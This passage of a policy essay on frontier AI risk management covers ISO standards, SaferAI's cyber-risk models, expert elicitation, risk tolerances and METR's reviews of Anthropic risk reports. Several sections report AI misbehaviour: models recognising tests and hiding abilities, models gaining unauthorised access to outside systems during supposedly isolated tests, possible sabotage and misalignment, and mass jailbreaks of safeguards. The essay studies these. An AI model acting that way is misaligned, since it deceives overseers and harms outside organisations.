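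The comparison covers only what the companies published, and some of the missing work may take place internally, as the paper acknowledges. Companies have since revised several of the policies. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, now address part of the last row in the table. SaferAI staff contributed to the paper, so it is not a neutral verdict on SaferAI's proposals. The paper recommends new standards for frontier AI that combine the systematic approach of ISO standards with the specific tests and safeguards in company policies, rather than replacing those policies with ISO standards.

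### Keeping the process and changing the content

Ziosi and colleagues continued this work in their April 2026 survey. For each stage from planning to mitigation, they reviewed the literature, described current practice, and listed unsolved problems along with the people best placed to solve them. They left out consultation, monitoring and record-keeping to keep the task manageable, and deliberately proposed no solutions.

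They sorted the problems into three types:

- a lack of scientific or technical consensus, as on how to design capability tests that remain valid while models improve;
- a conflict with established risk management, as on where to draw the boundaries of a system that other companies modify and reuse;
- poor implementation of something people already agree on, as when developers fail to consider foreseeable misuse.

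Nearly half of the 39 problems are conflicts with established risk management, about a third concern implementation, and about a fifth concern a lack of consensus. The conflicts are not necessarily strong evidence against ISO 31000, because developers are responsible for some of them. For example, criteria for acceptable risk are difficult to tie to actual harm, largely because developers use capability thresholds instead. A critic could blame that difficulty on the companies' method as easily as on the standard.

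Ziosi and colleagues keep the order of steps in ISO 31000, partly to bring AI safety practice closer to traditional risk management. For the content of those steps, they give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which sets out requirements and recommendations for people who draft standards, covering the safety of people, property and the environment. Guide 51 defines risk more narrowly than ISO 31000, as the probability and severity of harm, so a death counts whether or not it affects the developer's objectives.

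Guide 51 also ranks the ways to reduce risk, whereas ISO 31000 lists treatment options without ranking them. Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. The maker of a food processor would first try to design one that cannot cut a finger, then add a lid that stops the blade when someone opens it, and only then print a warning.

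For AI, the closest equivalent of an inherently safe design is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Filters on requests and answers are like guards, and usage policies are like warnings. Ziosi and colleagues rank safeguards in roughly this order, but the evidence for the ranking is mixed. Filtering training data seems able to prevent a model from learning complicated scientific subjects, but it does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning" techniques, which are meant to remove knowledge after training, are easy to undo with carefully chosen prompts or further training. A developer that trusted a safeguard because it changed the model itself could therefore be overconfident.

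The medical device standard ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019) builds a full process on this definition of risk. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor whether the controls work throughout the life of the device. It covers harm to patients, users and other people, and its scope excludes "business risk management", so a manufacturer could not satisfy it by insuring itself against lawsuits.

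ISO 14971, the medical device standard, depends even more on intended use than ISO 31000 does. The manufacturer normally specifies the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the users and the setting. A developer of a general-purpose model could not complete that description. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable, so a developer could choose a lenient one.

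The draft European standard on AI risk management has the same strengths and weakness. The draft, as published by iTeh Standards, adopts Guide 51's definition of risk, excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" and moves ISO 31000 to an annex that imposes no requirements. It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society rather than the organisation's objectives. But it bases the risk management process on an AI system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. According to JRC, the Commission's request for these standards left out the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The standard may be useful to a company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model, but the model's developer will need something else.

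### Tailoring ISO 31000

Defenders of ISO 31000 can reply that organisations are supposed to adapt it, since ISO states that they can customise the guidelines to their own context. *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces a note to the definition of risk, according to which objectives "can have different aspects and categories". A developer could therefore adopt the objective that nobody should die because of its models. An attack on strangers would then count as an effect on the company's objectives, and the rest of the process could proceed as usual.

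Developers that already want to protect the public can tailor ISO 31000 to address harm to outsiders. The public has more reason to worry about developers without that aim, which may choose to ignore such harm. ISO 31000 advises organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders, but a developer with narrow objectives could still claim to follow it.

The objection about scope is weaker when a developer uses a model internally, because such uses can have a well-defined scope and context, as Ziosi and colleagues note in the 2025 comparison. For example, a developer might specify that 2,000 engineers will use a coding agent for six months, and that the agent may edit training software but may not open stored model weights or approve its own changes. The developer could then identify specific risks, such as the agent altering a safety test, and name a risk owner with authority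 to suspend the agent's access.

This use of ISO 31000 could be valuable because companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. The 2026 survey cites researchers who suspect that rules for such decisions may be largely absent, and who recommend learning from how other fields handle dangerous pathogens and experimental reactors. Even in a well-defined setting, however, the effects may not stay inside the company, as OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face illustrates.

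Developers of publicly released models can learn how the models are actually used through monitoring and customer contracts. They can then update the scope, though they will learn about some uses only after the harm has begun.

A regulator could address the problem of narrow objectives by specifying which effects a company must count. The draft European standard does this for the systems it covers by listing health, safety and fundamental rights. A rule for general-purpose models could require developers to count deaths and economic damage outside the company, and forbid them from counting insurance as a reduction in risk. A developer could then follow the ISO 31000 process using criteria based on the public's losses rather than the developer's own.

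ISO's risk management committee has a group working on societal risk, so a future edition might cover risks to people outside the organisation more fully. But the published scope of the draft revision still refers to risk that organisations face. Until that changes, protection for the public depends on the objectives the developer chooses or on a rule outside the guideline.

### The comparison with electricity

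A more radical objection is that nobody should try to manage the risk of a general-purpose model as a whole. Electricity also has many uses, and no one sets a single risk tolerance for all of them. ISO's medical device standard lists electricity among the sources of risk that a manufacturer must manage. The maker of a heart monitor has to protect patients from shocks, and the power company doesn't need to know that the monitor exists. On this view, AI developers should supply a general capability, and the companies that build products with it should manage the risks.

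This division of work is sensible for many ordinary harms. A hospital that uses a model to summarise medical records can check the summaries against its own records far better than the developer could. But a person who wants help with a cyberattack can ask the developer's chatbot directly. If the developer does not manage that risk, there may be nobody else who can.

AI models are also a less dependable basis for products than electricity. The maker of a heart monitor knows what voltage to expect, but a company that builds on an AI model has no equally dependable specification, because small changes in wording can alter the model's behaviour and people keep discovering ways to defeat its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

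The electricity industry also does not leave all risk to appliance makers. The survey reports that in British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, whatever customers do with the electricity. Reactor operators and heart monitor makers must each control the dangers of their own equipment. The same division in AI would make developers responsible for dangers that come from the model itself, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and leave the hospital responsible for checking its summaries.

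## Whether risk can be estimated well enough to compare with a tolerance

A developer can keep to a risk tolerance only if it can tell whether a model's risk exceeds it. SaferAI accepts that early estimates will be rough and expects them to improve once developers publish them and others criticise them. Sceptics think the estimates are so uncertain that developers should rely on tests of what a model can do.

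### Why AI risk is hard to estimate

AI developers have few past incidents to count, so they need modelling and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable. Some risks have no past incidents. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early SaferAI study, describes loss of control over an AI system as unprecedented by definition.

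Even for cyberattacks, which are common, the records are poor. Criminals rarely describe their failed attacks, victims often keep successful ones quiet to protect their reputations, and unnoticed attacks go unreported. Values for the same statistic can differ widely between sources.

Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. A risk model that included encryption as a necessary step would give inaccurate estimates for many of the group's current attacks.

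AI companies and governments also each hold only part of the knowledge needed to estimate the risk, so neither can do it alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse the models and where society is vulnerable.

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and hides an ability or behaves better than usual. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than the company believes.

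Finally, nobody can assign a probability to a route to harm that nobody has thought of. Leaving it out of the total risk estimate has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

### The incentive to report a low figure

A developer that must stay below a limit has a reason to want low estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could use the uncertainty in the process to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

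The earlier worked example shows how little this would take. With ten criminal groups and a chance of success that rose from 0.5% to 2%, the model added 0.15 successful attacks a year, and the safeguards had to block 80% of misuse to meet the tolerance of 0.03. Suppose the developer instead assumes eight groups, a 1.6% chance with the model and a 0.6% chance without it:

8 × (0.016 − 0.006) = 0.08 added successes a year

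The safeguards now need to block only 62.5%. Each assumption has changed by a fifth, and none would look unreasonable on its own. The developer might not notice that it had made every choice in its own favour.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or require companies to use more assessors from more varied backgrounds, including some from outside the company. A company could also divide a risk into stages and give each stage to different people. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps with the initial idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, producing or releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one stage cannot easily steer the overall estimate, though whoever chooses the stages and the assessors can still influence it.

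### How a test score becomes a probability

SaferAI has made the most detailed attempt to overcome these difficulties. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI researchers and outside specialists built nine risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, all of which measure harm in dollars. In the simplest, an amateur breaks into a company's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. Others cover ransomware, sabotage of power grids and espionage by a leading state.

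The researchers divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 categories, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection and moving from one machine to another. They keep a step if failing at it would end the attack. They then estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did, and multiply the results.

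Suppose, with invented figures, that a ransomware attack has four steps.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 30% | 45% |
| Run the malicious software | 60% | 70% |
| Reach the important machines | 50% | 60% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 85% |
| **Whole attack** | **7.2%** | **16.1%** |

The chance of a successful attack more than doubles, although no single step becomes more than one and a half times as likely to succeed. Small errors in the estimate for each step compound in the same way. If an attack has ten steps and each is estimated to succeed 80% of the time, the estimated chance that the whole attack works is about 11%. If the true figure for each step is 90%, the chance is about 35%.

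To connect these probabilities with AI, the researchers use two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers rank the tasks in each test by difficulty and choose five as markers. For Cybench, they rank tasks by the fastest human team's time on each. For BountyBench, they combine four rankings by a language model and ask a cybersecurity expert to check some of the order.

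For each marker, experts, or in most scenarios a language model standing in for them, then estimate how likely attackers would be to succeed at this step if they had an AI system that could complete every task up to that marker. They estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage from each attack in the same way. Anyone who knows a model's test results can then look up the corresponding risk, including for models that do not exist yet.

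However, neither test measures social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Phishing by amateurs depends on this skill, and it was the scenario with the largest estimated increase in risk from current AI. The language model that supplied the phishing estimates had to infer how well an AI system could deceive an office worker from how well that system could solve programming puzzles.

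### How far the experts agreed

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. Each estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. A full set had 50 estimates, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, and each estimate included a best guess, a range and a reason. The researchers left out some steps that were already very likely to succeed. The experts then discussed their answers at an online workshop led by people with a strong record in forecasting, and gave final figures.

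Estimates differed much more for amounts, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% and an amount has no upper limit. Disagreement about amounts also grew as the AI became more capable, so it was greatest for the most capable systems, which a risk tolerance is mainly meant to control.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were far from their colleagues but still confident. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, and seems to have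 overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. They compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, where the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of amounts were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' answers could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's.

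A developer with an incentive to report low figures might choose language models as estimators simply because they are quick and cheap, and it would probably get a lower estimate as a result. A rule that set a tolerance without specifying who should estimate the risk would do little to prevent this.

### What the nine risk models found

The researchers compared a world in which attackers had no useful AI with one in which they had the best AI of October 2025. At that time, leading systems completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The estimated risk was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could complete every task.

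The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that existing AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those the researchers had used for attacks without AI. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so part of the fall came from the shape of the ranges. A company that accepted these estimates uncritically might conclude that its AI model reduces the risk of espionage.

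No single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, or for most of the uncertainty. Better data on one quantity alone, such as the number of attackers, would not make the totals precise.

The researchers also assumed that attackers could bypass all of an AI model's safeguards, and they did not model how defenders might use AI to protect themselves. Both choices probably make the estimates too high, while the cautious language model probably makes them too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

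The main checks were for plausibility. A specialist reviewed each set of starting values, and one cybersecurity expert checked all the language model's estimates for implausible figures. The reviewers could catch careless answers but could not show that the accepted ones were right. The researchers say no objective data links a test score to a change in real-world risk. They present their figures as illustrations rather than forecasts, and argue that publishing them lets critics find exactly where they disagree.

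Wisakanto and colleagues took a broader approach in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a systematic method for identifying and analysing AI risks, adapted from nuclear power and aviation. Assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. Bands suit weak evidence better than exact figures do, but a company can still choose the lower of two neighbouring bands. If this method and SaferAI's gave similar results, the agreement would not be fully independent support for either, because Wisakanto advised Murray and colleagues on SaferAI's method.

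### Checking estimates against events

The obvious way to test a risk estimate is to compare it with what happens. This works for frequent events, such as phishing, if somebody keeps a reliable count, but it works badly for the rare disasters that concern supporters of a risk tolerance.

Suppose a developer estimates that its model adds 0.03 successful attacks a year, but the true figure is 0.3, ten times the tolerance. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a year without one is 74%, compared with 97% if the estimate were right. A year without an attack therefore gives the developer very little evidence about whether its estimate is right, and by the end of that year it will probably have replaced the model.

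The same problem affects arguments based on a safe record. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. With no incidents in eight weeks, we can be 95% confident only that the underlying rate is below about 20 a year. Such a record is useful evidence against frequent, obvious failures but provides almost no evidence about an event that might happen once in a decade.

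Counting incidents is also difficult, even for a company with complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

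Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used its model Claude to examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious. The first count was a quarter too low, although the company owned all the records and wanted to disclose the incidents. Criminals who use AI at home leave far fewer traces, so a low number of reported attacks might only mean that investigators missed many.

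### The comparison with nuclear power

SaferAI hopes that AI will follow nuclear power, where estimates of risk were also controversial at first. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The study traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core, and estimated the probability of each sequence.

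Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission said it no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of risk as reliable.

That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of danger. People had reason to distrust its estimate of the total risk, but its ranking of the dangers would have helped them decide what to fix. SaferAI similarly recommends its own risk models for setting priorities, but not yet for deciding directly whether a risk is acceptable.

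The comparison also supports using expert judgement. According to the early SaferAI study, the commission successfully asks experts for estimates where data are lacking. Koessler and colleagues note that, besides relying on calculations for individual plants, the commission uses its safety goals to decide whether all plants need new requirements. This resembles their own proposal to use a risk tolerance to set capability thresholds.

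But nuclear engineers had advantages that AI developers lack. They could test thousands of valves and record how often they stuck, and the same reactor might run for decades. They were also estimating accidental failures rather than the actions of someone looking for the weakest part of the plant. American regulators treat deliberate attacks on reactors differently, by describing a threat that each plant must be able to defeat. AI misuse is more like those attacks than like a stuck valve.

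AI developers may also have less time to improve their methods. SaferAI acknowledges that the nuclear power and aviation industries developed theirs over decades, partly by learning from failures. An AI company may release several models in a year, and a new ability can make part of a risk model obsolete before anyone has tested that part.

### How much error a decision can tolerate

An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. SaferAI's calculation multiplies four quantities: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. If each could be three times too high or too low and the errors were independent, the result could be about nine times too high or too low. If all four were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 81.

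The next table applies such errors to the estimate of 0.15 added successes a year. The tolerance is still 0.03, and the developer has installed safeguards that block 80% of misuse.

| How wrong the estimate is | True added successes a year, without safeguards | Share of misuse the safeguards must block | Added successes a year if they block 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 0.015 | None | 0.003 |
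| Three times too high | 0.05 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Correct | 0.15 | 80% | 0.03 |
| Three times too low | 0.45 | 93% | 0.09 |
| Ten times too low | 1.5 | 98% | 0.3 |

In the best case the developer needs no safeguards, and in the worst case its risk is ten times the tolerance even with the safeguards it has installed. The developer cannot tell from the estimate alone which of these situations it is in.

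An uncertain estimate can still be compared with a tolerance if its whole range lies on one side of the limit. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, any value above 0.3 means that the model exceeds the tolerance without safeguards, and any value below 0.003 means that it does not. Estimates between those values are inconclusive. If researchers could reduce the possible error to a factor of three, only estimates between 0.01 and 0.09 would be inconclusive. The estimate of 0.15 would then show that the model needed safeguards, though not exactly how strong they should be.

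In their trial, for example, Anterola and colleagues estimated damage so far above the $1 billion reference that they could reasonably conclude the model needed restrictions, even though they could not estimate the damage precisely.

When the range includes the tolerance, the developer has to know what the limit applies to. Suppose it gives a 25% chance to the lowest figure in the table, 50% to the middle one and 25% to the highest. The average is:

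0.25 × 0.015 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.45 added successes a year

The average is three times the middle estimate because the highest figure contributes most of it. The share of misuse that safeguards must block therefore depends on which figure the developer compares with the tolerance. It is 80% for the middle estimate, about 93% for the average, and 98% for the worst case.

SaferAI's results suggest that this is a practical problem. The human experts' range for the ransomware scenario was so lopsided that the average lay above the middle half of the estimates. A tolerance of "no more than 0.03 attacks a year" would therefore let a developer choose whichever summary of the estimates was most convenient. The tolerance would have to specify a limit on the average, or on the chance of exceeding a certain number of attacks, before anyone could check whether the developer had met it.

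An uncertain estimate can also be good enough to act on when a safeguard costs much less than the damage it is expected to prevent. Using the probabilities above, raising the share of blocked misuse from 80% to 98% would prevent an average of about 0.08 successful attacks a year. If each attack did $100 million in damage, the improvement would save about $8 million a year. If it cost $1 million, a developer should make it without waiting for a better estimate. If it cost $50 million, or stopped many security researchers from doing legitimate work, a better estimate would be worth paying for first.

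Comparisons between models can be more reliable than estimates of total risk. In the worked example, a stronger model that raised the chance of success to 5% would add three times as many attacks as the first model. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of criminal groups, which affects both estimates equally. A developer could therefore justify giving the stronger model better safeguards without knowing the true risk from either. But if the stronger model also attracted new criminals, the ratio would be wrong too.

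These cases partly support both sides. A rough estimate can show that a model's risk is far above a developer's tolerance, or that one danger deserves more attention than another. It cannot support a strict rule when the result is close to the tolerance, so a developer's claim to be just below its tolerance is very little evidence that the risk is actually below it.

### METR's review of a risk judgement

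Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lets readers see how an outsider checks a judgement about risk. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

The rating depends on several claims, each with its own verbal grade. Anthropic grades severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown as "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this grade, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only a grade of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

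Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of such misalignment is 50% before any evidence, and that each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 6%. If two of them relied on tests that a misaligned model would recognise and pass, those two would provide no evidence, and the chance would be 20%.

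In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment methods.

They were much less satisfied with the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

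The doubt about detection is especially serious. Suppose an assessment would give a result of "low" 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. For someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely, a "low" result would raise the probability that the risk was low from 50% to only 60%. The company could therefore carry out every step of its assessment honestly and still learn little from the result.

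METR's reasons for agreeing will also not hold for long. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do enough damage, the argument weakens with each more capable model. In this respect the review supports the developers' view that capability tests currently provide the best evidence. But it also shows why developers will need other evidence once models have the relevant abilities, since the tests will then no longer be reassuring.

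Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, so they had limited means of checking the company's account. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made some minor edits after hearing from the company and kept their conclusions.

In an earlier case, a May review by METR (2026) considered Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone, but later evidence persuaded it to agree. A reader who saw only the final agreement might assume that the original argument had been convincing.

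METR had much more access when it studied the same risk in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But it questioned Anthropic's judgement about the early warning threshold for automated research, which it thought those models might already have crossed. This case runs against the usual argument for capability thresholds, which is that people can agree on them more easily than on risk.

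More access did not remove the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing but cannot repeat the assessment.

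## Who should set the tolerance, at what level and against what baseline

Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, because even a perfect estimate of a model's risk does not determine that limit. The AI field has no settled method for choosing it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update to a review of AI risks by international experts, lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk among the weaknesses of developers' policies.

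### Limits in other industries

Proposals for AI often borrow numbers from industries where regulators already cap risk. The table gives examples that Koessler and colleagues collected. Their two sets of figures for accidents with 1,000 deaths come from a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

| Industry | Limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely |
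| UK nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public |
| Dutch nuclear power | 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths; 1 in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths | An accident that kills several people |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million | An accident that kills 1,000 people |
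| Swiss industrial sites and tunnels | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | An accident that kills 1,000 people |

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable level ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, so the most lenient rule allows 100,000 times as much risk as the strictest. A developer that promised to be "as safe as other industries" would have to specify which industry.

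Some of these limits protect each individual, while others restrict accidents that kill many people at once. Many regulators cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million a year. For a technology that reaches all eight billion people, that cap would allow either 8,000 separate deaths every year or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies. Most people would not regard these as the same risk, which is a good reason for a separate limit on large accidents.

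The Dutch nuclear rule is especially strict about large accidents. It caps the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths at 10⁻⁵ / N², so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. A limit on expected deaths alone would require it to be only ten times less likely.

### The three bands of ALARP

The UK nuclear limits divide risk into three bands. A risk above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is below one in a million, the operator need not reduce it further. If it is between the two, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

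For example, a plant might expose a neighbour to a one in 50,000 chance of death each year, which is in the middle band. A new valve would cost $2 million and prevent an estimated $1.5 million of harm. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the operator would not install the valve, but under ALARP it should, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. The operator could refuse a $100 million cooling system that prevented the same amount of harm.

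The principle comes from a 1974 British workplace safety law, and regulators of American nuclear power and international shipping have adopted it. Critics object that "grossly disproportionate" is vague, and that the principle can make organisations too cautious and discourage innovation.

ALARP would require a developer already below the upper limit to add cheap safeguards, which a single ceiling would not. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues supported this arrangement. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave average scores of 1.25 to a limit above which risk is unacceptable, 0.91 to a lower limit below which it is broadly acceptable, and 0.90 to applying ALARP between them.

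The principle may be weakest for the most valuable models. If a three-month delay would cost a developer $5 billion in sales, the developer could argue that the delay was grossly disproportionate to almost any reduction in risk. The upper limit on risk would then be the main constraint on the developer.

### How much a limit covers

A risk limit is hard to interpret without knowing which risks it covers. US regulators used to limit the expected number of casualties per rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers, which were explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three dangers together. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the new limit looks more than three times as lenient as each of the old ones.

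The change did affect individual launches. A rocket expected to cause 60 casualties per million launches from debris, and five from each of the other dangers, would have failed the old debris limit but passes the combined limit, with a total of 70 per million.

If an AI developer is allowed a 1% yearly risk for each of 20 independent scenarios, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18% a year. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise stricter limits when each limit covers fewer scenarios.

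They give the same advice for shorter periods. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business cycle, but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The area the limit covers also matters. The US nuclear regulator considers individuals within one mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles. But a cyberattack can strike anywhere, so a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world.

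Whoever sets the tolerance must also decide which effects count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a tolerance could include harm directly from developing or using a model, such as an attack by a malicious user, and exclude indirect effects such as job losses.

### How the examples for AI compare

Campos and colleagues give two examples, a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage and a 10% yearly chance of an attack that damages critical infrastructure. These are illustrations rather than recommendations, but both probabilities are far higher than one in a million.

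Part of the gap comes from the units, because the aviation limit applies to one hour of flight. If the world's airliners together flew 50 million hours a year (a round figure for illustration), a rate of one in a billion per hour would allow 0.05 catastrophic failures a year across the industry, or one every 20 years. That is more frequent than 1% a year.

The difference from nuclear power is harder to dismiss. If we value a life at $10 million, $500 million in damage is equivalent to 50 deaths. The Dutch formula would limit the probability of an accident that size to one in 2.5 million a year, so the 1% example is 25,000 times as lenient. The conversion is crude, because people may care more about deaths than about an equivalent financial loss, but no plausible value of a life would make the two limits match.

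The 10% example would be alarming as a policy. A 10% annual chance amounts to a 65% chance of at least one such attack over ten years. If five developers each used the full allowance and their risks were independent, the chance would be 41% in a single year.

But a developer could not simply adopt a nuclear limit, because with current estimates it could not show that a dangerous model's risk was below one in a million. Under SaferAI's halt rule, it would have to stop work on any model that might exceed the limit. A tolerance of 1% is easier to compare with an estimate, but it accepts a level of danger that regulators reject elsewhere. Campos and colleagues suggest a cost-benefit analysis for such departures from other industries' limits. The analysis would have to show that AI's benefits are large enough to warrant the extra risk, and that the people exposed to the risk will share in the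 benefits.

### Three ways to choose a level

Regulators have generally used one of three methods to choose an acceptable level of risk. One is to look at people's revealed preferences, meaning the risks they accept in activities such as driving. The method is questionable for AI because drivers choose to drive, benefit from the journey and have some control over the danger, while a person who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI. Everyday choices also don't show how much risk people would accept of a disaster that could kill millions. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues were, on average, neutral about this method (−0.02).

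Most regulators have instead copied limits from other industries or countries. This is quick and spares a regulator from defending its own number. It works best when the benefits are similar, as when the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, then the other main way to generate electricity. Frontier AI might discover medicines, write software and design weapons, so it is unclear what it should be compared with.

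The third method is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have used systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They divided airline revenue, their measure of aviation's benefit, by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the ratio to ships. For example, if aviation earned $1 billion for every death, a type of ship that earned $10 billion a year would be allowed to cause ten deaths a year. Under the same rule, an AI company with $100 billion in annual revenue would be allowed to cause 100 deaths a year.

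Revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth to society. A cure for a disease might earn its developer little compared with the value of the lives it saved, while a profitable product might mostly take customers from a rival. Koessler and colleagues still think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because AI's possible benefits may have no parallel in other industries.

When both the benefits and the harms could be enormous, an analyst using this method could reach almost any tolerance by choosing among defensible assumptions. If a model brought $2 trillion in benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $100 trillion, the two would balance at a 2% yearly chance of disaster. If the benefits were only $200 billion, they would balance at 0.2%. For a disaster that killed everyone, the answer would also depend on how much weight the analyst gave to people not yet born.

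The benefit of going ahead also depends on the alternative. If a developer could obtain most of the same benefits six months later with much better safeguards, the benefit of going ahead now is only what society would lose during the delay. Counting the full value of the technology would make a high risk look more reasonable than it is.

Koessler and colleagues add that the choice of limit depends on how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. A strict limit will sometimes block a safe model, and a lenient limit will sometimes allow a dangerous model. They favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

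### Who should decide

At present, the developer usually sets the tolerance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards, overseen by a board committee. A developer knows its models best and can respond within days. But it receives the profits from a release, while other people bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, and would have companies set limits only if regulators do not.

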